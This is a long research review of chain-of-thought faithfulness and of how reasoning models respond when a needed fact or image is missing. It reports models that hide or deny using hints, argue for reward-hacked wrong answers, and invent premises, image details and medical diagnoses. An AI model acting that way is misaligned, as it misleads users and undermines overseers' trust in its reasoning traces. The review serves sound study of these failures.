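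### What an omission shows

The most important objection to the hint experiments is that their hints are too easy. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" in a single forward pass, without writing anything about it. The evaluation group METR tested this objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty and attached them to math problems that the models could not otherwise solve. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, which ruled out lucky guesses. One of the harder hints was a programmer's note giving the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase.

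METR classed a hint as requiring written steps if the model had at most a 1% chance of working it out without them. In 21,272 runs with such hints, it found only three traces that plausibly neither mentioned the hint nor showed the steps for working it out. Models often ignored the hints otherwise, so METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make them rely on the hints, and this prompt may have made the models more open about using them.

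Scott Emmons and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with Google's Gemini models. *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, a later replication on other models, found that models often followed simple hints without disclosing them, but chose the answers suggested by complex hints only slightly more often than they did without the hints. For simple hints, the rate at which models followed a hint without disclosing it exceeded the no-hint baseline by 3 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and by 38 in GPT-5.5.

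METR's result depends on what counts as disclosure. METR counted a trace as faithful if it either mentioned the hint or showed every major step in working it out. Suppose the hint is that the answer equals 7 + 8 × 2. A trace would pass even if the model claimed the numbers came from a dream and then did the arithmetic. When METR checked only whether the trace mentioned the hint, models were not reliably faithful even with complex hints. A model has to write out a difficult calculation, but it can still omit where the numbers came from.

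Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating omission as unfaithfulness. A network's computation involves far more than a few paragraphs can hold, so every trace leaves something out. In some models, more than half of the traces that the hint test flagged counted as faithful by other measures. Zaman and Srivastava also found that models mention hints much more often when they have a larger budget for reasoning, which suggests that some omissions result from a lack of room. Anthropic's results point the other way, because the traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it.

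A trace can accurately list the steps a model took but omit information that influenced them. *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* describes how this hidden information can bias a series of small choices while the resulting argument stays plausible.

This defense does not cover false statements. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites reasoning models that used a hint while denying they had seen one. Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers if they matched a hint. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. In many traces, the models argued at length that the wrong answer was right. A reader who assumes such a trace is only incomplete will still come away with false beliefs about the subject.

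### Training models to disclose

When Anthropic trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by rewarding correct answers to hard math and coding problems, its traces at first named what influenced its answers more often. The rate then leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another, so most traces still left the influence out.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, directly rewarded traces for disclosing what influenced the answer. One model answers a question with a hint, and a second model reads the trace and predicts what the first would answer without the hint. The prediction is easy if the trace correctly attributes the answer to the hint, but likely to be wrong if the trace credits a hint that made no difference, so a model cannot score well by always crediting the hint. After a wrong prediction, the first model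 rewrites its trace to state the influence, and training makes the rewritten version more likely than the original.

To score disclosure, Hase and Potts combine two rates:

G = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)).

Recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the second model identifies from the trace, and a false alarm is an answer that it wrongly attributes to the hint. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised recall for gpt-oss-120b from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Recall also improved on hints and question sets that were new to the model. Training usually lowered accuracy by one or two points.

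One question was whether it had been wrong to eat a husband's last donut. Before training, the model agreed with the user that it was not wrong. In its trace, the model noted the user's opinion but justified its answer by calling the matter minor. After training, the model first concluded in its trace that eating the donut had been wrong, then stated that it would change its answer to match the user's view. It still deferred to the user because the training rewards reporting the influence accurately, not resisting it.

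The gains carried over only partly to other measures. In Qwen3-235B, training raised G from 34% to 72% for hints in favor of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. A note that a timetable has expired is also a reason against using it, so this weakness matters for outdated information. Hase and Potts also tried replacing the hints with related questions, such as one asking for the least of something instead of the most. Training for these improved predictions by only about two points, and on two of the four question sets the improvement came from more consistent answers, not more informative traces. Training on either hints or related questions did not help with the other.

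The measured benefit of an earlier method, verbalization fine-tuning, depends heavily on the choice of measure. This method, too, trains a model on traces rewritten to mention the hint. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, it reduced undetected influence from 88% to 6% in its developers' tests. In Hase and Potts's comparison, it raised G by 5 points, while their own method raised it by 27.

### When the trace leaves out a source

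Unlike the hints in these experiments, which point to an answer, an old timetable supplies a premise. If a model works out an arrival time from last year's 9:06 departure, the trace will probably include 9:06, because the calculation uses it. But the calculation is the same whether the time came from a current timetable, an old one, the model's memory or a guess, so the model doesn't need to write down the source to do it. A trace containing "The train leaves Aldham at 9:06" and correct arithmetic would pass METR's looser standard even if it left out the source, which is the one detail from which the traveler could have realized that the time might be out of date.

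A longer trace gives readers more to check, but it can remove the clearest sign that the model doesn't know the answer, which is its failure to give one. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten attempts at each question. With a limit of 1,024 thinking tokens, at least one attempt ended without a yes or no on 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that figure fell to 6.5%. The researchers found questions that the model had declined to answer for lack of information under the smaller limit, but for which it invented reasons under the larger one. The rate of contradictory pairs also rose slightly. About 80% of those pairs included a question that the model had failed to answer yes or no at least once under the smaller limit.

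Changing the input, as in the hint experiment, can reveal some of the influences that the trace leaves out. If replacing the old timetable with the new one changes the answer from 10:40 to 11:40, the timetable determined the answer, whether or not the trace mentions it. A guess is harder to detect because there is no document to replace. Repeating the question may help, since an invented time can change between attempts, as the film's release date did. A time that stays the same is much weaker evidence, because a model can recall the same outdated timetable on every attempt.

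## What models do when a needed fact is missing

The question itself can show that a fact was missing, even when a model invents a premise and there is no document to replace. If the information given fits more than one answer, a model that commits to one has filled the gap from memory or made something up.

### When the context supports only one answer

A question is answerable if the context supports exactly one answer. Suppose a payphone charges one rate for the first 16 minutes of a call and 20 cents for each minute after that, and someone asks what a 36-minute call costs. The last 20 minutes cost 20 × $0.20 = $4.00, but the problem doesn't give the first rate. If that rate is r dollars a minute, the call costs

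16r + $4.00,

and the context supports nothing more definite. A model that silently assumes a rate of $0.25 writes 16 × $0.25 = $4.00, adds the other $4.00 and answers $8.00. If it assumes $0.30, it writes 16 × $0.30 = $4.80 and answers $8.80. Both traces are arithmetically perfect, but every cent of error in the guessed rate puts the total off by 16 cents.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define a missing premise formally. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to a question Q that follow logically from the premises P. Removing a premise Pᵢ creates a missing-premise problem if

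|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P without Pᵢ, Q)| ≠ 1,

where the bars count the answers in the set. If an answer has to be a dollar amount, the payphone problem has one answer with the first rate and none without it. Neither $8.00 nor $8.80 follows from the problem, although both are consistent with it.

Whether a fact is needed depends on the question. If someone asks only whether the call costs more than $3, the answer is yes whatever the missing rate is, because the last 20 minutes alone cost $4.00.

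Solvers also use facts that problems don't state, such as the number of days in a week. A model has to supply these itself, and people can disagree about whether a supplied fact is common knowledge or made up.

### Five ways to respond

In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort responses to missing-premise problems into five kinds and assign each a reward for training and a score for testing. The examples below apply their scheme to the payphone problem.

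| Response | Example | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent invention | The call costs $8.00. | −1.0 | 0 |
| Stated assumption | Assuming the first 16 minutes cost 25 cents each, the call costs $8.00. | −0.3 | 25 |
| Plain abstention | The cost can't be determined, because the first rate is missing. | 0.3 | 50 |
| Conditional answer | At r dollars a minute for the first 16 minutes, the call costs 16r + $4.00. | 0.6 | 75 |
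| Request for the fact | What is the rate for the first 16 minutes? | 1.0 | 100 |

The ranking makes sense when a user can reply. In an automated task with nobody to ask, the formula would be more useful than the question. The scheme also ranks a stated assumption and a conditional answer far apart, though a reader who knows the real rate can correct either one.

To build test problems, Tong and colleagues had a language model identify which conditions each step of a solution used. The model then removed or altered a condition that the answer depended on and rewrote the problem so that it still read naturally. Three human experts checked the 274 problems in the final benchmark, and GPT-5 sorted the tested models' responses into the five kinds.

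GPT-5 also had the highest score of the nine models tested, at 20.1 out of 100. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.2. GPT-5's figure is doubtful, because the paper also lists its scores on six types of altered problem and none is above 11.5, while an average cannot exceed the highest score that goes into it. Even if 20.1 is correct, at most about 40% of GPT-5's responses left the answer open, since every response that does so earns at least 50 points. Thinking made no consistent difference. It lowered one Qwen model's score from 12.3 to 6.8 and raised another's from 6.7 to 7.5.

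Some of the problems are also open to dispute. One defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n for any positive whole number n less than 10, a limit the original problem did not have, and asks for 11. A model that applies the rule anyway gets [11] = 12 and then [12] = 28. The benchmark counts this as an unsupported answer, though many people would extend the rule in the same way. No model scored above 0.2 on problems of this type, so a strict standard for what counts as missing may partly explain the low overall scores.

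Tong and colleagues then turned about 30% of the training questions into missing-premise problems and used their rewards to train small models. They compared the results with those of two simpler reward schemes. One rewarded only correct answers to complete problems, and the other also rewarded "I don't know" when a problem had no answer.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, missing premises (score) | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, missing premises (score) | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K (%) |
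|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 83.7 | 3.3 | 80.4 |
| Correct answers only | 8.7 | 93.9 | 6.2 | 84.2 |
| Correct answers and "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0 | 51.3 | 83.3 |
| Five-level reward | 51.7 | 91.5 | 53.6 | 81.4 |

Rewarding only correct answers made Qwen3-8B much worse at handling missing premises, but Llama improved slightly. This may be because Qwen3-8B started out better at the task, having already been trained on the researchers' synthetic examples before reinforcement learning began, and so had more room to decline.

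The five-level reward did only a little better than the reward for "I don't know". A model that gave a plain abstention to every problem would score 50, so scores of 51.7 and 53.6 don't show that the models usually asked for the missing fact or gave a formula. The researchers also caution that the benchmark favors their method because it uses the same five categories as the training reward.

### Removing one premise from a math problem

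Fan and colleagues tested older models on simpler versions of the problem. They made four sets of unanswerable questions. One consisted of formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" Another paired each story with a question from a different story, so that a passage about Paco's cookies ended with the question of how many pencils "she" has. For the other two, they removed one necessary condition from problems in GSM8K and MATH. GPT-4o judged whether each response identified the missing premise and either declined to answer or asked for more information.

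The table shows results for the altered GSM8K problems. Length is the average number of tokens in a response, including the trace.

| Model | Type | Length, complete problem | Length, premise removed | Abstained, premise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | General | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | General | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | General | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
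| o3-mini | Reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen2.5-32B | Reasoning | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

Reasoning models typically wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing, while the general models wrote about the same amount or less. The extra text rarely led a model to abstain. In much of it, the models repeated earlier steps, reread the question or speculated about what the user had meant. In DeepSeek-R1's responses, the average number of hedging words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" rose from about 4 to 45. When the model was asked for the value of *a* and given no other information, it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

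The models did much better when the gap was obvious. On the mismatched stories, every general model abstained at least 92% of the time, while o1 abstained 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 84%. A story about cookies clearly doesn't include a count of pencils. The GSM8K problems still looked complete after a number was removed, and the gap became apparent only once a model started solving them.

The reasoning model o1 abstained more often than any other model on the altered GSM8K problems, so the results don't show that all reasoning models are bad at this. It abstained on only 0.3% of the complete problems, which rules out a general habit of declining. The models are also hard to compare because they differ in training data, size and developer. A small experiment gives better evidence that the behavior can spread through training. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's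 responses to the unsolvable formulas. On GSM8K, the fine-tuned model wrote longer responses and abstained less often when a premise was missing.

### Comparing models before and after reasoning training

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, made the comparison more directly by testing reasoning models alongside the general models they came from. They tested 20 models on a benchmark of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Only some of the questions leave out a fact needed to answer them. For example, a user says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't state its weight. Other questions rest on a false assumption, ask for an opinion, have no known answer, leave the user's intention unclear or concern events after the model's training.

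The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Abstaining on every question would give perfect recall, so the researchers also checked precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high. A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Recall varied widely by type of question. Models had nearly perfect recall on one set of questions with no known answer, but some models almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical cases with details left out. Model size had little effect, and average recall was about the same across Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

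Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average in two open-weight models, s1.1 32B and a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Both learned to reason by imitating another model's traces, so the comparison doesn't directly test the reinforcement learning behind most commercial reasoning models. Tülu 3, an open series with a published checkpoint for each training stage, provides some evidence about reinforcement learning. Its abstention rate fell after the stage that used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

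The drop also occurred in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are supposed to be strongest. For three of these datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question. The payphone problem, for example, would become "How much does a 36-minute call cost?" The reasoning models often made up the missing context and used it to produce an answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens, before forcing it to answer. Accuracy on answerable questions rose with the limit. Abstention stayed flat on the altered GSM8K problems and got worse on another set of unanswerable math problems. The distilled Llama model followed the same trend, but results for o1 were mixed. Abstention should have improved with a higher limit if the main cause were forced answers cutting models off before they could conclude that a question had no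 answer, so forcing is probably at most a contributing factor.

The result fits what Arcuschin and colleagues saw in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave a yes or no more often when it had more room to reason. Fan and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues tested no models newer than early 2025, and Tong and colleagues ran their benchmark on models from 2025 or earlier. The studies are good evidence that more reasoning does not by itself make a model better at handling missing premises, but they don't show much about how often the leading models of late 2026 invent a missing premise.

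All three studies judge the final response, which may leave out doubts that appear in the reasoning trace. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore measures separately how often a model detects in its trace that information is missing and how often it then abstains.

### When an image or a text never arrives

Sometimes a whole file is missing because a user forgot to attach a photograph or the upload failed. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models questions about images in 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes, without attaching the images. The leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average, without expressing doubt. When the prompts included extra instructions of the kind evaluators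 often add, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

The models made up specific details, such as license plate numbers and expiration dates. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images it had never received, it named diseases more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. Some of the diseases, such as melanoma and a type of heart attack, would need urgent attention. The reasoning traces looked like those written about real images.

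A correct answer to a question about an image doesn't show that the model had the image. On six widely used benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy when researchers withheld the images. Many of the questions must contain enough clues in their wording or answer choices to be answered without the image, so the image is not always a necessary premise. But the models rarely mentioned using such clues, and instead described an image that would support their answer.

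GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it there was no image and asked it to guess. Tests that use guessing to screen out questions answerable without an image may therefore miss some. A better check is to run the same question with and without the image. If the answers hardly change, the model was probably not relying on the image.

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested whether ten models that read both images and text, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, can tell what they are missing. Each model received one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster, and had to name the film's genres. In the same reply, it stated whether the input was sufficient and what it would answer if it also had the other one. The researchers then supplied both inputs and compared the new answer with the old one.

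| Task | The two inputs | Model predicted a change | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | Plot summary and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow through a network | The same problem as text and as a picture | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Whether a function is even, odd or neither | The same problem as text and as a picture | 0.0% | 7.4% |

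The figures are medians across models and missing inputs. In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, answers changed more often than the model predicted, and in the other two they didn't change at all.

When models called an input insufficient, they were usually right. On the film task, the answer changed in a median of 77.6% of those cases. But they gave this warning for only 13.9% of the answers that changed. For the rest, they listed genres and said the plot summary or the poster was enough.

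A model's answer can change even when no fact is missing. In the two mathematical tasks, the text and the picture contain the same information, so a model that labeled either one sufficient was correct. Its answer changed because it could not read both forms equally well. The film and driving tasks are better tests of missing information, though the driving set has only 55 questions. On the film task, adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change, but a more lenient rule still gave a median of 62.9%.

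The prompt's wording explains some of the gap. It told models that repeating their current answer was the expected response if the other input would add nothing. Without that line, two of the open-weight models predicted a change on the film task more often, with the median rate rising from 10.3% to 32.0%, but this was still well below the rate at which answers changed. All ten models also ran with thinking turned off. Turning it on made little difference to the gap in two small Gemma 4 models, but the researchers did not test the larger models or the two commercial ones with thinking on.

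### When the fact exists but the model does not know it

The payphone problem has no single answer, however much a model knows. A question about a particular film's release date does have one, but the model may not have learned it. The model should abstain in both cases, but a search can then find the release date, while only the user may know which payphone they mean. Anyone who reads the payphone problem carefully can find what is missing, but the wording of the film question doesn't show whether a given model knows the date.

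The research firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess at such facts. Its benchmark, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced, originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The current version, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes, leaves out questions that had become too easy. It defines the hallucination rate as

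incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted),

where each term is a number of answers. Correct answers don't enter the formula, so the rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. The table's rates for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The other two rates are from the benchmark's current page. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

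| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A model can have a high hallucination rate and still give few false answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Dividing that by the 21% of questions it doesn't get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. A model with 40% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would give wrong answers to only 2.4% of the questions, but it would leave nearly 58% without a full answer. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a false answer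 would do and whether the user can look the fact up.

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, far below those of OpenAI's best models. Some wrong answers are not guesses, because a model may have learned something false or out of date with no sign that it was wrong. The formula counts these errors the same way as wrong guesses.

Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was higher at high effort than at medium effort. This resembles the AbstentionBench result that more reasoning can reduce abstention. But two measurements from one model, published at different times, are weak evidence of a general effect.

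These rates are the most current evidence on how leading models respond when they lack a fact, but they don't reliably predict how the same models would handle the payphone problem. In AbstentionBench, models that nearly always abstained on one kind of unanswerable question rarely abstained on another. A model that usually abstains when it can't recall a date might still assume a price of 25 cents a minute, because it can finish the calculation without recalling a fact.

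## Why models notice a gap and answer anyway, and what changes that

Many reasoning traces that end in an invented answer include an earlier statement that a fact is missing. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, gave 404 unanswerable questions to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight reasoning model. Its trace explicitly identified the gap in nearly four out of five cases, and in 42.7% of those the model still gave an unsupported answer.

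### Telling detection apart from abstention

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, published in May 2026, measures this behavior with three rates. Take N questions that each lack a needed fact. Let D be the number whose traces recognize that something is missing, A the number whose final answers abstain, and B the number that do both. Then

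detection rate = D / N,

overall abstention rate = A / N,

abstention given detection = B / D.

A language model assigned the labels and agreed with human annotators about 96% of the time. In practice, the paper reports A/D for the last rate because annotators checked 200 abstaining responses and found the gap recognized in all of them.

The questions came from altered math problems and four parts of AbstentionBench, including its medical cases. The commercial and open-weight models tested abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of them, although they did well on complete questions. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 abstained least often. It detected 45.3% of the gaps, but abstained on only 41.1% of those it detected and answered the rest.

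The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train this model and the larger Qwen3-30B on a mixture of complete and incomplete problems. They rewarded correct answers to complete problems and abstention on incomplete ones. Qwen3-30B's overall abstention rate rose from 21.1% to 63.6%. Its detection rate after training was 77.8% according to the paper's text but 69.4% according to the tables, so the model abstained on either 82% or 92% of the gaps it detected. Either way, in most of the remaining failures the model never mentioned the gap.

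### Signs of the gap inside the model

A trace may leave out a gap that the network has registered, so several groups have looked for signs of the gap in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tested behavior. They gave five open reasoning models 1,000 unanswerable math problems, told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing, and allowed each model to write up to 10,000 tokens.

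| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | Reached no conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 17.9% | 29.3% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 22.4% | 23.5% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | 35.0% | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2% | 18.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.5% | 17.0% | 30.6% |

In every model, more than half of the failures were traces that ran out of tokens, often while returning repeatedly to the missing fact. A benchmark that counts only abstentions scores these the same as invented answers, even though they don't mislead anyone.

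The researchers then interrupted the failed traces at various points and asked for an immediate answer. The models abstained correctly at some stopping point on 53–85% of the problems they had left unfinished and 19–47% of those for which they had invented an answer. These figures are generous because a long trace offers many chances to say "I don't know". Across all stopping points, the models said "I don't know" 6–37% of the time on problems that ended in an invented answer, compared with 70–87% on problems that ended in an abstention. When asked why a problem was unanswerable, the models could nearly always explain, but that question reveals that the problem has a flaw.

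To look inside the models, Liu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. It computes

p = σ(θ · x),

where x is a list of activations from one layer, θ is a list of learned weights, and σ converts the result into a probability that the problem is unanswerable. The probes became more accurate as the trace went on, and most passed 80% by the end. Part of that rise could have a trivial cause. If the model has just written that a value is missing, its activations will reflect that sentence, and the probe may be detecting the text.

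Reading the activations before the model writes anything avoids this problem. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, did so for ten instruction-tuned models, which are models trained to follow users' requests. They compared the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer with that of the most likely token that would begin an abstention:

Δ = z(answer) − z(abstain).

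The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, Δ is higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, so the models do distinguish between the two. But Δ favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Because Δ is approximately a sum of contributions from the network's parts, the researchers could trace it to individual parts. Those that favor answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favor abstaining tend to act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. Amplifying the parts that favor abstaining by up to threefold reduced unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised needless abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that read the same parts separately cut needless abstentions to 12.7% and made more accurate decisions overall.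 The network therefore contained more information about whether a question was answerable than it used in its own decision.

"Later" here refers to layers within a single run, not to lines in a trace. The models also wrote at most 256 tokens, so the finding does not directly explain why a reasoning model drops a concern it raised a thousand tokens earlier.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that break a formal rule, such as asking for the cotangent of −540°. This value is undefined because it requires dividing by zero, but models sometimes answer 0. In 11 models, a single direction in the activations separated impossible problems from ordinary ones before the model wrote any text. This direction was almost perpendicular to the one associated with refusing harmful requests, with an average cosine of 0.087 (1 would mean the two directions were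 the same). Training models to refuse harmful requests therefore seems to do little to make them decline impossible ones.

The causal evidence is stronger for impossible questions than for missing premises. Adding or subtracting the direction while Mistral-7B wrote changed whether it treated a problem as invalid 33–44 percentage points more often than a random direction did. On questions that a passage did answer, adding the direction made four models treat them as unanswerable only 4–24 points more often than a random direction did. The reverse test, on passages that lacked the needed fact, gave no reliable result because the models almost never abstained on them to begin with.

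### People and models on the same questions

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared models with people. They recruited 126 participants online and analyzed responses from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, then worked through six questions from a pool of 12 school math and 12 common-sense questions.

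For each question, participants first chose "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable." They then typed the answer or an explanation of what was missing. Correct choices earned points toward a small bonus, and some questions were worth more than others.

People recognized unanswerable questions well above chance, though less reliably than answerable ones. They spent about the same time on both, with an estimated difference of 3%. The plausible range runs from 13% in one direction to 21% in the other, so the difference could be moderate.

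The reasoning models, which came from six families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters, abstained less reliably than people did. Their traces for unanswerable questions were at least as long as those for answerable ones, even though the models were told in the prompt that information might be missing and that they should stop as soon as they noticed. Another model labeled each sentence of the traces, and the first mention of missing information came within about the first quarter of the text.

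The models may not have settled the matter by then, because a first mention can be a passing doubt that the model still needs to check, and the prompt had told them to look for gaps. The comparison with people is also loose, because participants had to choose between two buttons and had just seen examples, while the models wrote freely.

### Whether training on solvable problems is to blame

The usual explanation is that reasoning models learn from problems that all have answers. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, as in the accuracy reward that DeepSeek described. A guess that is right with probability p earns p on average, while an abstention earns nothing, so guessing is never worse. If a wrong answer cost c, guessing would pay only when

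p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of 1, a model would gain by guessing only if it was more likely to be right than wrong.

This incentive applies to the training problems, and a model does not necessarily carry the habit over to incomplete ones. To test whether it does, Tsvilodub and colleagues compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The instruction-tuned versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were better at answering than at abstaining. The researchers attribute the difference to reasoning training.

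Their main statistic can't fully support that conclusion, because the distance between answering and abstaining would also grow if reasoning training only improved the answers. The paired models can also differ in other ways. In one pair, the reasoning version is a Llama model that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output rather than through its own reinforcement learning.

Tong and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they changed only the reward. Rewarding only correct answers hurt one of their two models but not the other, so training on solvable problems does not harm every model.

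The habit also seems to start before reasoning training. Nguyen and colleagues found it in models trained only to follow instructions. Du and Hu examined six base models, which had learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. These models already had the signal for impossible problems, and it was nearly perpendicular to the direction for refusing harmful requests. Later training therefore can't have cut a connection between the two, though it may have failed to build one. Rewards for answering probably strengthen a tendency that already exists.

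### Instructions and interruptions

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that it may abstain. Li and Gu used a two-sentence instruction to answer if the information given is enough and to abstain otherwise. On Qwen3-4B, this raised the share of unanswerable questions handled correctly from 47.0% to 74.8%, while accuracy on answerable ones barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.3%. The instruction contains no facts about any question, so the model must already have been able to recognize many of the gaps.

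But an instruction has to be in every prompt, and it often fails. Liu and colleagues' models were given one and still abstained on only 18–52% of the problems. Their remedy uses the probe to estimate, at the end of each segment of the trace, the probability that the problem is unanswerable. If the estimate passes a threshold, software inserts a warning that information may be missing, forbids unstated assumptions, and ends the reasoning.

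On a separate set of problems, this raised Qwen3-14B's abstention rate from 54.2% to 78.2% and lowered its accuracy on answerable problems by 1.5 points. The inserted warning was essential, because a model that has to stop needs some indication that it can stop without answering. When the software only cut the reasoning short, Qwen3-8B left fewer problems unfinished but invented answers to 30.3% of them, up from 16.6%.

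The method requires labeled examples to train the probe and access to the model's activations, which users of commercial models don't have. It may also add little to a strong instruction. When Tsvilodub and colleagues tried it on a version of Qwen3-4B already instructed to stop when it found a gap, the abstention rate stayed at 79%, and the model abstained on a third of the answerable questions.

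### Judging before solving

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap* introduces Judge-Then-Solve, a training method that makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to answer it. The model starts its reasoning trace by listing what the question provides, then checks whether that is enough and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must end the trace and abstain. Otherwise it solves the problem as usual.

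For example, suppose a model is asked how many slices are left after Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. The model should note that the total number of slices is missing, and stop there.

Training begins with 1,091 examples of this format, written by another model. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward of

R = format + consistency + task + length.

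The format term is 1 if the verdict is in the right place and the text after it follows the rules. The consistency term is 1 if the final response does what the verdict implies. The task term is 1 for correctly answering a complete question or abstaining on an incomplete one, −1 for abstaining on a complete question, and 0 otherwise. The length term ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 and applies only to failures. It favors shorter traces when the model should have abstained and longer ones when it should have found the answer.

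| Model | Method | Gaps detected | Abstained | Abstained, given detection | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 2,606 |
| | Instruction | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 715 |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 1,765 |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 349 |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 2,839 |
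| | Instruction | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 960 |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 1,200 |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 343 |

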